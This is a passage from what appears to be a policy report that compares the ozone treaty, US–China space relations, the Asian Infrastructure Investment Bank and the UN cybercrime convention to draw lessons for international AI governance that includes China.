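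The Chinese government responded with a crackdown (Inside Climate News, *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*). By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. NOAA attributes about 60 per cent of the global fall to the region, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) conclude in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the response probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But foam and other products in the region still held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and it will slowly leak out.

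The episode shows that factories can still break a treaty after their country joins it. It also shows the value of an independent check. Scientists could tell that somebody was making CFC-11 without entering a Chinese factory or relying on Chinese reports, although they took about six years from the start of the increase to raise the alarm.

### Payments or penalties

Most scholars who have studied China's decision give more weight to the money. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive". Pfluger also thinks payments mattered most for both countries and that the threat of sanctions reinforced them. DeSombre argues that the trade restrictions could not have brought in countries able to make their own CFCs, because those countries could have formed a trading bloc outside the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the promises made in Montreal had to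 become "tangible assistance" before developing countries would give up expanding their use of CFCs.

The order of events supports them. Chinese ministries knew about the trade restrictions when they decided to hold out for aid, and the first import ban didn't change their minds. China joined only after the London meeting created the Fund. It had other reasons to join, including its reputation and the environment agency's hope of gaining influence at home, but it had those reasons before London too.

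However, the penalties probably mattered more than DeSombre suggests. Imports supplied 40 per cent of the CFCs China used in 1991, and members were due to stop selling to outsiders in 1993. The ban on refrigerators was also approaching. China's refusal to sign without aid may have been a bargaining position that it would have dropped if the rich countries had refused to pay. India, which was more reluctant, joined as its potential export market shrank, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

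Barrett thinks the treaty needed both payments and trade restrictions. The payments left developing countries no worse off for joining, and the restrictions made them worse off if they stayed out. In the earlier model, the payments lower the cost of joining and the restrictions make the outside option less attractive. Restrictions alone might have worked eventually, but they would have confirmed India's complaint about green imperialism. With payments alone, China and India could have kept demanding more money. The payments seem to have determined when China joined, while the restrictions probably limited their size.

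### How far the comparison applies to AI

As with CFCs, China came late to an AI industry that others had built, it fears depending on foreign suppliers, and an agreement without it would leave out one of the largest producers. The ozone treaty shows that such a country can accept demanding rules, including an end to a useful industry, if the terms are right. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a successful climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially, and that achieving only one or two of these is easy. The Montreal Protocol did all three. The AI declarations China has signed so far have attracted members but required very little of them.

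The biggest difference is what the rich countries shared. A CFC substitute replaces the dangerous product and gives its owner no military advantage, so every factory that adopted one made other countries safer. An advanced chip makes AI more capable, including the kinds a safety agreement would try to limit, and Washington believes Chinese forces could use it. The nearest equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a safety tool, such as a better way to test or secure models. Washington would find a fund for such tools much easier to accept than a supply of chips, despite RAND's warning about sharing safety research. Beijing might also value the fund less, since some foreign testing tools are already free.

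Business interests were also easier to align on ozone. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the substitutes, and the treaty opened new markets for substitutes as it closed those for CFCs. Nvidia would also profit from selling more chips to China, but the US government sees those sales as a security risk, a concern it did not have about refrigeration technology.

Scientists abroad can also detect the gas released when a country secretly makes CFCs, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. Satellite images can be used to find large data centres and estimate their power use, but neither the images nor an inspector's count of the chips can show what the chips are computing. Checking that would be far more intrusive than sampling the air.

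Finally, CFCs do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they are released, as the OECD notes, so every country gained when any country stopped releasing them. Some benefits of AI safety, such as keeping biological weapons from terrorists, are shared in this way. But China and the United States also care about which of them has the stronger AI, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The ozone bargain is therefore a better guide to agreements on misuse and accidents than to limits on how powerful each country's models may become.

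## Space, where an excluded China built its own programme

The ozone treaty drew China in by helping it replace the chemicals it had to give up. The United States has made no comparable offer in space. It has barred exports of American satellites and their parts to China since the late 1990s, kept China off the International Space Station, and since 2011 largely stopped NASA from working with Chinese counterparts. China now has its own space station and satellite navigation system, and a lunar project with foreign partners. It has stayed in the UN treaties and committees that govern space, but it only occasionally works with the United States on preventing accidents.

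### What the United States withheld

In the 1990s Chinese rockets launched American-built communications satellites. Two of those launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, took part in reviews of the failures. According to the trade site New Space Economy, a 1999 congressional report alleged that American manufacturers had given China technical information that improved its missiles. Space rockets and long-range missiles have much in common, so the worry was reasonable, though the amount of help is open to dispute.

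In a 1998 law, Congress had already moved satellites and their components from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list. The United States had banned arms exports to China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, so the change closed the Chinese market to American satellites. It also stopped other countries from launching satellites with American parts on Chinese rockets. In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the more lenient Commerce list but kept the ban for China.

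The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European countries signed the founding agreement of the International Space Station in 1998, and there is no procedure for other countries to qualify for membership. A Chinese vice minister of science said in 2007 that his country hoped to become the seventeenth partner. The United States was opposed, and China was not invited.

The third restriction is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the congressman who put it into a spending bill in April 2011. Congress has renewed it every year since, according to *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*, a discussion held by the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space. Wolf was worried about technology transfer, but he also said he wanted to limit collaboration until China's human rights record improved, which was in effect a condition unrelated to space that Beijing was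 never likely to meet.

The version in the spending bill that the House took up in January 2026, published on govinfo, bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to work "bilaterally in any way" with China or any Chinese-owned company. It also bars spending on visits by Chinese officials to NASA sites. The bans do not apply if NASA, after consulting the FBI, certifies that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not knowingly involve officials whom Washington holds directly responsible for human rights abuses. NASA must tell Congress at least 30 days beforehand.

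The amendment does not apply to the armed forces, multilateral meetings or private money. In 2017 an American company, NanoRacks, carried a Chinese university's experiment to the ISS for a fee. But officials have tended to read the law broadly. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference at one of its centres, and it reversed the decision only after other scientists threatened a boycott and Wolf himself said that it had misread his law. There have been a few exchanges of data and samples, so Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* slightly overstates the law's effect when it concludes that the law has in practice "completely stalled" talks on cooperation between the two agencies.

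### What China built

China finished assembling the Tiangong space station in 2022. It has three main modules, normally houses three people and is much smaller than the ISS. On 25 November 2026 Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan became the first foreigner aboard, according to Xinhua's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026). The ISS has received people from more than 20 countries, so Tiangong is only starting to compete as a place to send astronauts. China opened it to foreign experiments sooner. In 2019 the UN's space office and the Chinese agency chose nine projects involving institutions in 17 countries.

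BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, has covered the whole world since 2020. Ships, phones and aircraft can use it much as they use the American GPS, and it can also guide Chinese missiles. China built it as a rival to GPS and then worked to make the two compatible. The American and Chinese governments agreed in 2017 that their civilian signals should work together, and Xinhua reports that 11 international organisations, including those for civil aviation and shipping, have written BeiDou into their standards. A parallel system can therefore operate inside common technical rules. Beijing wanted BeiDou to do so because a receiver that works with both systems is easier to sell.

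China had help from Russia, which sold it equipment and know-how for human spaceflight in the 1990s and trained two Chinese astronauts. China thus got from one state some of what another refused to supply, as India did when it bought uranium from France and China.

### Two lunar groupings

The International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), which China and Russia announced in 2021, is a planned Moon base with equipment in lunar orbit and on Earth. Russia is to supply a nuclear power plant for it. The United States leads a separate effort, Artemis, and asks partners to sign the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that it launched with seven other countries in October 2020. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), from the news site SpacePolicyOnline, lists ten of them, including openness about plans, help in emergencies and the release of scientific data, and describes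 them as applying only to governments' civilian activities.

The Accords have far more members than the lunar station. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). Counts of the station's members differ. In October Russia's space agency counted 16 countries, including Russia and China, and two international organisations, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. The space agency did not name the newest member. A month later Xinhua reported a combined total of 17 "countries and international organizations", plus more than 50 research institutions. The Secure World Foundation had listed only 13 countries in July.

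Mike Gold, who helped write the Accords at NASA and now works for a space company, said in January that China's coalition had failed to add a national partner since 2024 (SpaceNews' *Oman signs Artemis Accords*). He has an obvious interest in the comparison, and it is not quite fair, because a government can sign the Accords without owning a satellite or promising to build anything, whereas the ILRS is a construction project. However, the Accords' terms are public, unlike the principles of the Chinese-led project.

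Senegal, Serbia and Thailand belonged to both the ILRS and the Accords as of 17 July 2026. Seven more countries signed the Accords between then and October, so the overlap may have grown. Neither side makes countries choose, which is also true of WAICO and the Western-led AI bodies. Gold calls each ILRS member that signs the Accords "a special victory". China also has scientific partners outside the ILRS. France and Italy, which have signed the Accords, had instruments on Chang'e-6, which brought back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024.

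The Accords are open to any government, but signing them would not let Chinese astronauts join Artemis, because the Wolf Amendment would still prevent it. China also objects to the terms. Under the Accords, mining the Moon does not in itself count as claiming territory, and operators may declare "safety zones" around their sites. Chinese critics think these rules would let the first arrivals keep others away from the best sites. China may become more favourable to the rules, since it could reach some of those sites first.

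### How much of this exclusion caused

Chinese and American writers alike often say that the Wolf Amendment pushed China into building its own station. The dates don't support that.

| Project | When China decided on it | Exclusion usually blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Space station | 1992, as the last of three steps | ISS agreement of 1998, Wolf Amendment of 2011 |
| BeiDou | 1994 | Lost role in Europe's Galileo system, after 2004 |
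| Lunar probes | 2004 | Wolf Amendment |
| ILRS | 2021 with Russia | Wolf Amendment, Artemis Accords of 2020 |

China's leadership approved the human spaceflight programme in September 1992, with a permanent station as its final stage. China launched a small test laboratory five months after Wolf's bill became law, so engineers had built it before then. *The Wolf Amendment and Beyond* (New Space Economy, 2025) says Wolf's supporters presented the law as writing down an older practice. If so, the exclusion dates back to the 1990s, but the plan for a station is still older than the agreement that shut China out of the ISS.

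Exclusion probably did remove an alternative. If China had become a partner in the ISS in 2007, its leaders might have delayed their own station, made it smaller or spent the money on a module for the shared one, but they are unlikely to have given up on a national station. A state that sees human spaceflight as proof of its standing wants a station of its own, and the Soviet Union and the United States had each built stations before they built one together.

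Satellite navigation is a better example of denial speeding up a Chinese programme. In 2003 China agreed to join Galileo, the European Union's planned rival to GPS, and promised €200 million. European governments then kept it out of the system's management and its more sensitive parts. In 2006 China announced that BeiDou, until then a regional system, would eventually cover the world. China had started BeiDou long before, because its armed forces could not rely on a signal that the Pentagon controlled, but losing a real share in Galileo removed the main reason to keep BeiDou regional. In terms of the earlier model, China's outside option improved because exclusion had made taking part in Galileo less valuable.

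Exclusion affected the form of the lunar station more than its existence. China had sent two probes to the Moon before 2011 and would have gone there anyway. But it recruited a coalition five months after the first countries signed the Accords, when Russia had also lost interest in the American plan. A wish to lead its own group, also visible in WAICO, would explain the coalition about as well as resentment does.

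Unlike the others, the satellite export rules cost the exporter sales. They applied to sales to allies as well as to China, so foreign buyers began to look for satellites without American parts. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them between 2007 and 2012. The line ended after American investigators found that a US supplier had mislabelled its components. In 2014 the US Commerce Department estimated that the rules had cost American space companies roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012. European firms would have taken some of that business even without the rules. China, meanwhile, developed its own large communications satellites, which it now sells abroad.

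### China inside the common rules

China joined the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space in 1980 and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty in 1983. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, forbids countries to claim the Moon and makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. In 1988 China joined three further conventions, on rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering satellites. It thus accepted the universal rules before Washington excluded it, and it did not leave afterwards. Staying is easier than joining. The treaty has never required China to cancel a mission, and it protects Chinese satellites as much as anyone's.

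Beijing has also used the UN committee to present itself as the more generous space power. In September 2026 it gave the United Nations in Vienna some of the Chang'e-6 soil for permanent display (People's Daily, *China's space program opens new frontiers for international collaboration*, 2026). In the same month it launched a programme to put small satellites between the Earth and the Moon and offered developing countries places in it (Xiong, *China to build international constellation for exploring Earth-moon space*, 2026).

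China's conduct in space has been worst over weapons. On 11 January 2007 it fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites, about 860 kilometres up, and broke it into more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Debris at that height stays in orbit for decades. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are supposed to consult others before doing something that could harmfully interfere with those states' activities. China consulted nobody before the test and took almost two weeks to admit to it.

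The timing was awkward because the committee in which space agencies coordinate on debris was due to meet in Beijing that April. China, a member since 1995, postponed the meeting. A few months later it joined the consensus on UN guidelines against destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris, though it could have blocked them. China has tested similar weapons since but has not produced another debris cloud like that one, so the guidelines or the embarrassment may have had some effect. Russia has also destroyed a satellite, as have the United States and India, which did so at much lower altitudes.

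In February 2008, a year after its test, China joined Russia in proposing a treaty to ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. The United States objected that the draft had no way to verify compliance and let countries build and keep ground-based missiles like the one China had fired. Both criticisms were correct, and a revised draft in 2014 resolved neither problem.

The United States made a narrower proposal. In 2022 it promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on others to do the same. China was one of nine that voted against. Its diplomats complained that the text did not cover developing, deploying or using the weapons, an omission that suited a country that had finished its testing. This resembles the objection that a country behind in AI might make to a freeze, but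 China already had anti-satellite missiles, so military rivalry alone seems enough to explain it.

### Warnings, samples and a cracked window

Satellites travel at more than seven kilometres a second, and if two operators both move to avoid a collision, they can move into each other's path. They need to tell each other who will move. For a long time, this communication went mostly from the United States to China. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute points out in The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* that the US Space Force, which the amendment doesn't cover, warns China when something may come close to Tiangong. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had just contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time and had offered to move its own satellite. He said his colleagues had celebrated.

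Other attempts at coordination went badly. In 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had seen no significant danger and knew of no Chinese attempt to contact it, while China said its emails had gone unanswered. In December 2025 SpaceX complained that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of one of its own, and that nobody had coordinated the launch with the company.

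Scientific exchange has been a little easier. NASA shared observations of a Chinese landing site in 2019 and obtained orbital data for China's Mars probe in 2021. In April 2025 China gave researchers in six countries, including the United States, access to samples from its Chang'e-5 mission. NASA had told Congress in 2023 that it would let scientists it funds apply for the samples, so the exception in the law works when there is time to use it.

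An emergency usually leaves too little time for the 30 days' notice that US law requires. In early November 2025 Chinese controllers found that debris had apparently struck the Shenzhou-20 spacecraft and damaged a window, and they called off its return with three astronauts. The crew came home in another capsule, which left their replacements on Tiangong without a safe one until China launched an empty spacecraft about three weeks after the discovery. The Space Review notes that an American Dragon capsule could not have docked, because the two countries' separate programmes use different mechanisms, and that China accepted no American help if any was offered. Even if a Dragon could have docked, the notice period would have been longer than the whole episode.

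Dan Hart, a former satellite-launch executive, sees such cases as the easiest place to begin. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) includes Hart's case for repeal and Cheng's case against it. In a later debate with Cheng, Hart said that cooperation could ease a bad relationship and that NASA was able to protect its technology. An essay in The Space Review also argues that ordinary export rules already cover nearly all space technologies. Cheng thinks cooperation results from better relations rather than creating them. He gave the joint American and Soviet flight of 1975 as an example: "Apollo-Soyuz was a product of détente." He also asked what China would want from cooperation, which supporters of repeal seldom answer.

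Cheng is probably right about major joint missions, but his argument is weaker for collision warnings, which cost little and are most useful when relations are bad. Congress shows no sign of distinguishing between the two. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China criticised NASA in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* for supporting research with institutions tied to China's defence industry, and a Senate bill from the same year would again prohibit unauthorised cooperation.

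### How far the comparison reaches

The space case suggests that denying China compute need not drive it out of the UN's work on AI. But in space China already belonged to a binding treaty, dating from 1967, and AI has no equivalent. China's membership of that treaty does not show whether it will accept new obligations while under restriction.

The parallel space programme was also easier to build than substitutes for Nvidia's AI chips. A space station can fly with processors many years old, and China had been launching satellites since 1970. AI chips become outdated much faster, so Chinese chipmakers have to keep pace with Nvidia's new releases, a pressure that Tiangong's designers did not face.

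Collision warnings are the closest parallel in space to the planned AI incident channel. Both sides could track the same objects, knew what counted as an incident and stood to lose expensive hardware, yet the Chinese agency did not send NASA its first warning until 2025. AI incidents still have no agreed definition, and American officials who fear that a warning might count as exporting technology will hesitate, as NASA's did, unless someone settles the exemption before the first alert.

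## Parallel institutions without technology denial: the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the cybercrime treaty

In the nuclear, ozone and space cases, other states held technology that China wanted, so it is hard to separate the effect of being denied technology from the effect of having little say in the rules. China has also backed new institutions in two fields where nobody was withholding technology from it. It founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016, although it already belonged to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It also supported a United Nations treaty on cybercrime instead of joining one from 2001. The bank now works much like older development banks. The UN treaty copies most of the older treaty's main provisions, but governments are still arguing about what to add to it.

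### China's votes in the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends for development. In both, a member's votes depend mainly on how much capital it provides, which is meant to reflect the size of its economy. Voting shares change slowly because one country's share can rise only if another's falls. In 2011 China had the world's second-largest economy but only 3.8 per cent of the IMF's votes, less than Britain or France. The United States had more than 15 per cent, so it could block the most important decisions alone, since these need 85 per cent of the votes.

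IMF members agreed in December 2010 to give large developing economies more votes. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016. The World Bank had agreed on a smaller shift of its own in spring 2010.

| Institution | China's votes | US votes | Votes needed to block major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF before the reform | 3.8% | 16.7% | just over 15% |
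| IMF after the reform | 6.1% | 16.5% | just over 15% |
| World Bank after its 2010 reform | 4.4% | 15.9% | just over 15% |
| AIIB at its founding | 26.1% | Not a member | just over 25% |

Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in October 2013, while the IMF reform was stalled in Congress. A brief from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, links slow reform at the older institutions to the rise of parallel ones, and the timing fits. But Beijing also had other motives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, the bank began as a way to finance the Belt and Road. China also had huge currency reserves and construction companies looking for work abroad. Even if Congress had approved the reform promptly, China would have had 6 per cent of the IMF's votes and the United States would have kept its veto, so Beijing would probably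 still have wanted its own bank.

### How the bank attracted American allies

The Obama administration urged its allies not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, arguing that a Chinese-led bank might lend without proper environmental and anti-corruption rules. Britain applied anyway in March 2015, and American officials complained that London had barely consulted them. Germany, France and Italy followed within days, and Australia and South Korea by the end of the month. The bank had 57 founding members. In June, Dawn's *China to have veto power in AIIB* reported that the United States and Japan were the most notable absentees.

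The allies had little reason to refuse, and Washington could only express disapproval. Joining required some capital but did not reduce their votes at the World Bank, and it gave them influence over a bank that China was going to open whether or not they joined.

China gave up some control to attract other members. It provided $29.78 billion of the $100 billion in capital but took 26.06 per cent of the votes, according to China Daily's *Top 10 shareholders of the Asia Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015). The difference went mostly to smaller countries, because every member receives some basic votes and the founders receive extra ones. Even so, as the Center for Global Development pointed out, China kept slightly more than the 25 per cent needed to block decisions that require a three-quarters majority. This gives China a veto like the one the United States has in the IMF.

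### A new bank with familiar rules

The fear about standards proved exaggerated. In February 2016 the AIIB adopted environmental and social rules that require borrowers to assess the harm a project may do, compensate people who lose their land and consult indigenous peoples. The Asian Development Bank (ADB), whose largest shareholders are Japan and the United States, organised its 2009 rules around the same three subjects. The World Bank's newer framework has ten standards, including separate ones on labour and biodiversity, which the AIIB covers more briefly under its general standard.

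The AIIB's first environmental rules also left more to its managers' judgment than the Asian Development Bank's (ADB) did. The ADB had to publish environmental assessments for its riskiest projects 120 days before its board considered them. The AIIB initially set no deadline, which campaign groups criticised because villagers could learn about a dam too late to object. The AIIB has since added deadlines.

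The AIIB's internal rules are also similar to those of older banks. Natalie Lichtenstein, a former World Bank lawyer who became the AIIB's first general counsel, has compared them in detail and finds a mixture of "heritage and innovation". One difference is that the AIIB ties votes less closely to shareholding than many other development banks do. Lichtenstein knows the bank well but is not a neutral source, because she helped set it up.

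Lending alongside other banks brought the AIIB's practice closer to theirs. It signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank in April 2016, and three of its first four loans, approved that June, were joint projects with the World Bank, the ADB and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. On joint projects, the AIIB can apply its partner's environmental rules instead of its own. The cooperation has continued. AIIB (2026) announced in September that it was financing a factory in Türkiye with the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, and in October that it had signed an updated cooperation agreement with the World Bank.

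The AIIB has 111 approved members and has approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). The World Bank Group commits more than that in a typical year, so the AIIB supplements the World Bank's lending rather than replacing it.

The AIIB has also acted against the wishes of its third-largest shareholder, Russia. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its business in Russia and Belarus, probably partly because losses in Russia might have endangered the AAA credit rating that lets it borrow cheaply. Doubts about its independence remain. In 2023 Canada froze its dealings with the bank after the Canadian who ran its communications department resigned, saying that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this. Both of its presidents so far have been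 Chinese, just as the World Bank's have all been American.

### Why China and Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention

In 2001 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a cybercrime treaty for signature in Budapest. Parties must outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, and help one another preserve and share electronic evidence. Countries outside Europe can join if the Council's members invite them, and the United States, Japan and Brazil have joined. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

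China had no part in writing the Budapest Convention, and this seems to have mattered more than the convention's contents. In *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty*, Zhang and Creemers (2024) reviewed Chinese legal writing and found that many scholars admired the convention's drafting. Some said that China had learned from it when writing its own laws. But most saw it as the work of a "small number of Western states" and thought that making it the global standard would weaken the United Nations. Zhang and Creemers conclude that China's main aim was to have a UN treaty at all, and that particular clauses mattered less.

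India's behaviour supports this explanation. It brought its laws into line with the Budapest Convention in the 2000s and would have gained more than any other country from the technical help members receive. It still didn't join, largely because it had not helped negotiate the text. It signed the UN convention on 25 September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

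Russia, by contrast, did help draft the Budapest Convention. Alexander Seger, former head of the secretariat of the committee that oversees the convention, writes in Just Security that Russia took part from 1997 to 2001 as a member of the Council of Europe but never signed. Moscow's stated objection was to Article 32, which lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government if someone with the legal right to disclose the data agrees. Seger points out that G8 ministers had approved the same idea in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia wanted state control of information and had little interest in catching cybercriminals. A government that helps draft a treaty can still reject it if it wants something the others will not accept.

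Some Chinese lawyers share the objection to Article 32 because they fear that foreign states could use it for espionage. China also has practical reasons to want a wider treaty. Fraud made up 32 per cent of its cybercrime convictions between 2016 and 2018, and online gambling another 10 per cent, according to a Chinese judicial study that Zhang and Creemers cite. When Beijing made internet users register under their real names, many gangs moved to Southeast Asia. Chinese police need evidence and arrests in Cambodia and Laos, both of which signed the UN convention on its first day.

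### How the UN treaty came to resemble the old one

The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test* notes that Russia proposed a UN cybercrime treaty to the General Assembly in December 2019, with 17 co-sponsors including China. Western countries opposed it and lost by 79 votes to 60. China had a grievance about technology by then, because the United States had restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in May 2019. But those restrictions cannot explain China's position, because Chinese scholars were already arguing for a UN treaty by 2015.

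The Western countries failed to prevent the negotiations, but they joined them and shaped the result. The negotiating committee needed a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The 60 countries that had voted against starting the process were 43 per cent of those voting yes or no, enough to block a text they disliked. Russia wanted to include offences such as extremism and incitement to subversion, but its proposals failed for lack of support. China favoured a broad list of crimes but did not co-sponsor Russia's proposals.

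The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Seger says its "backbone" consists of provisions copied from the Budapest Convention. He has spent years defending the Budapest Convention, but a Russian official source, which had no reason to exaggerate that convention's influence, largely agrees with him. *The First Global Treaty against Cybercrime*, from the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, says that the new treaty reproduces or improves the older one's main rules and that little of Russia's first draft remains.

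More than ten countries joined the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, while the UN talks on the new one were under way, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). Seger attributes this partly to the attention the talks brought. In 2022 the convention's members also opened for signature a protocol that lets investigators in one country request some customer data directly from an internet company in another. The UN treaty has no similar provision, and only parties to the Budapest Convention can join the protocol. China has therefore obtained a global treaty much like the older one, but the Budapest members have moved on to closer cooperation without China.

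China and Russia signed the UN treaty in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, including Australia, Britain, Canada and two-thirds of the European Union's members, but not the United States. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified it. China's signature is unsurprising because it had campaigned for the treaty for years, but it has not yet ratified.

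### The human-rights objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and the technology company Cisco opposed the treaty. They said it would force states to set up "broad electronic surveillance" without protecting basic rights well enough, according to TechRadar's *New UN cybercrime treaty asks countries to share data and extradite suspects*.

The objection is strongest on evidence sharing. Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if no computer system was attacked. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could therefore ask another state for a journalist's messages. The other state may refuse, for instance if the act is not a crime under its own law or if it believes the request is politically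 motivated. These safeguards protect the journalist only if the state receiving the request chooses to use them, so two governments that both jail critics can cooperate freely.

*The Hanoi Convention* (2025), published by the hawkish American think tank FDD, calls the treaty "Russian-drafted" and says it aids censorship. Russia did not draft most of the text, but the censorship claim could become more accurate because the General Assembly also agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol covering further offences.

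*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes China's proposals for the protocol, submitted in August 2026. They would cover online gambling, terrorism and the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's list is longer and includes extremism and offences about historical content. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before they accept any new offence. Governments will discuss the protocol in January 2027. They have failed to agree on how far rights groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

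### When dissatisfied states build something new

The term "contested multilateralism" describes such moves. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) defines it as a coalition of states or other actors using one international institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. The coalition can move an issue to an existing body (regime shifting) or found a new one (competitive regime creation).

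They expect a challenge when dissatisfied states cannot change an institution from within and have somewhere else to go. If the threat to leave is believable, the institution should normally adapt, but it may not if the threat is mistaken for a bluff or someone with a veto blocks the change.

The AIIB follows this path closely. China was dissatisfied with its vote, had the money to start a bank and could not get the IMF reform through the US Congress. The bank is an example of competitive regime creation, although it mainly challenged American control, since its lending rules differ little from those of older banks. The cybercrime case began as regime shifting, when Russia and China took the subject from the Council of Europe to the General Assembly, and ended with a new treaty. Neither case required anyone to deny China technology. Morse and Keohane say they offer a framework, not a causal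 theory, so the fit shows that their categories are useful but does not explain why China acted.

Phillip Lipscy, another political scientist, argues that how readily an institution shares power depends on how easily its members can get the same service elsewhere. Institutions with many competitors adjust or lose members, while those with few can resist change and remain important, as he explains in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. Competition is limited when a service becomes more useful as more countries take part, or when a new provider is hard to set up.

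Lipscy tests this on the IMF and the World Bank in *Explaining Institutional Change*. The two have the same members and similar rules. But a country that wants a loan for a road can choose among many lenders, while one in a currency crisis has few alternatives to the IMF. The World Bank should therefore adjust faster, and it did for Japan, which became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place in the IMF until the early 1990s.

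China's experience since then mostly fits Lipscy's theory. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to raise China's vote from about 4.5 to 5.7 per cent. In 2023 the IMF's members agreed to increase every country's contribution by half, which left the voting shares unchanged. China also competed where the theory suggests it would be easiest, by founding a full development bank. By contrast, the $100 billion emergency fund that it created with four other large developing countries in 2014 still relies on the IMF, since a borrower normally needs an IMF programme to draw more than 30 per cent of its allowance.

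The theory explains less well why Congress finally approved the IMF reform. Approval came six months after the AIIB's founders signed its charter, and supporters of the reform had cited the new bank as a warning. But the AIIB doesn't rescue countries from currency crises, so it was not a real substitute for the IMF. Congress also got changes to the Fund's lending rules as part of the deal. The new bank may have helped by embarrassing Washington, but that is not the mechanism Lipscy describes.

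Treaties on police cooperation face few competitors in Lipscy's sense, because a treaty on evidence is much more useful if it includes the countries where the evidence is. Many of the largest internet companies are American, and the United States belongs to the Budapest Convention but has not signed the UN treaty. The Budapest Convention's members could therefore refuse to weaken it and still attract new parties. Lipscy's theory explains this resistance well, but it does not explain why the UN treaty copied so much of the Budapest Convention, which was a result of the UN's voting rules.

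### What pulled the new institutions towards the old

China had only a small say in the IMF and the World Bank, and none in drafting the Budapest Convention. In each case this was enough, together with its other interests, for it to support an alternative. These two cases show that a parallel institution such as WAICO could arise without technology denial, though they cannot show that denial has no effect on a country's choices.

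A rival institution can also lead to cooperation. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that because founding one is costly, it proves that the dissatisfied states are serious, which can persuade the others to accommodate them. Development finance is one of its two cases. The World Bank quickly agreed to lend alongside the AIIB after China had committed almost $30 billion in capital, which fits this argument. By contrast, supporting a UN resolution on cybercrime required very little of China, and the Budapest Convention's members offered it no similar partnership.

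The bank and the treaty moved towards existing rules because their backers needed governments and investors that already followed those rules. The AIIB wanted European shareholders and cheap loans from private investors, and it still needs both. Supporters of the UN treaty needed Western votes to finish the text. They will need them again for the protocol, but governments that share Russia's or China's view of online speech can go further among themselves. WAICO has neither EU members nor private lenders to satisfy, so its standards could move further from Western ones than the bank's have.
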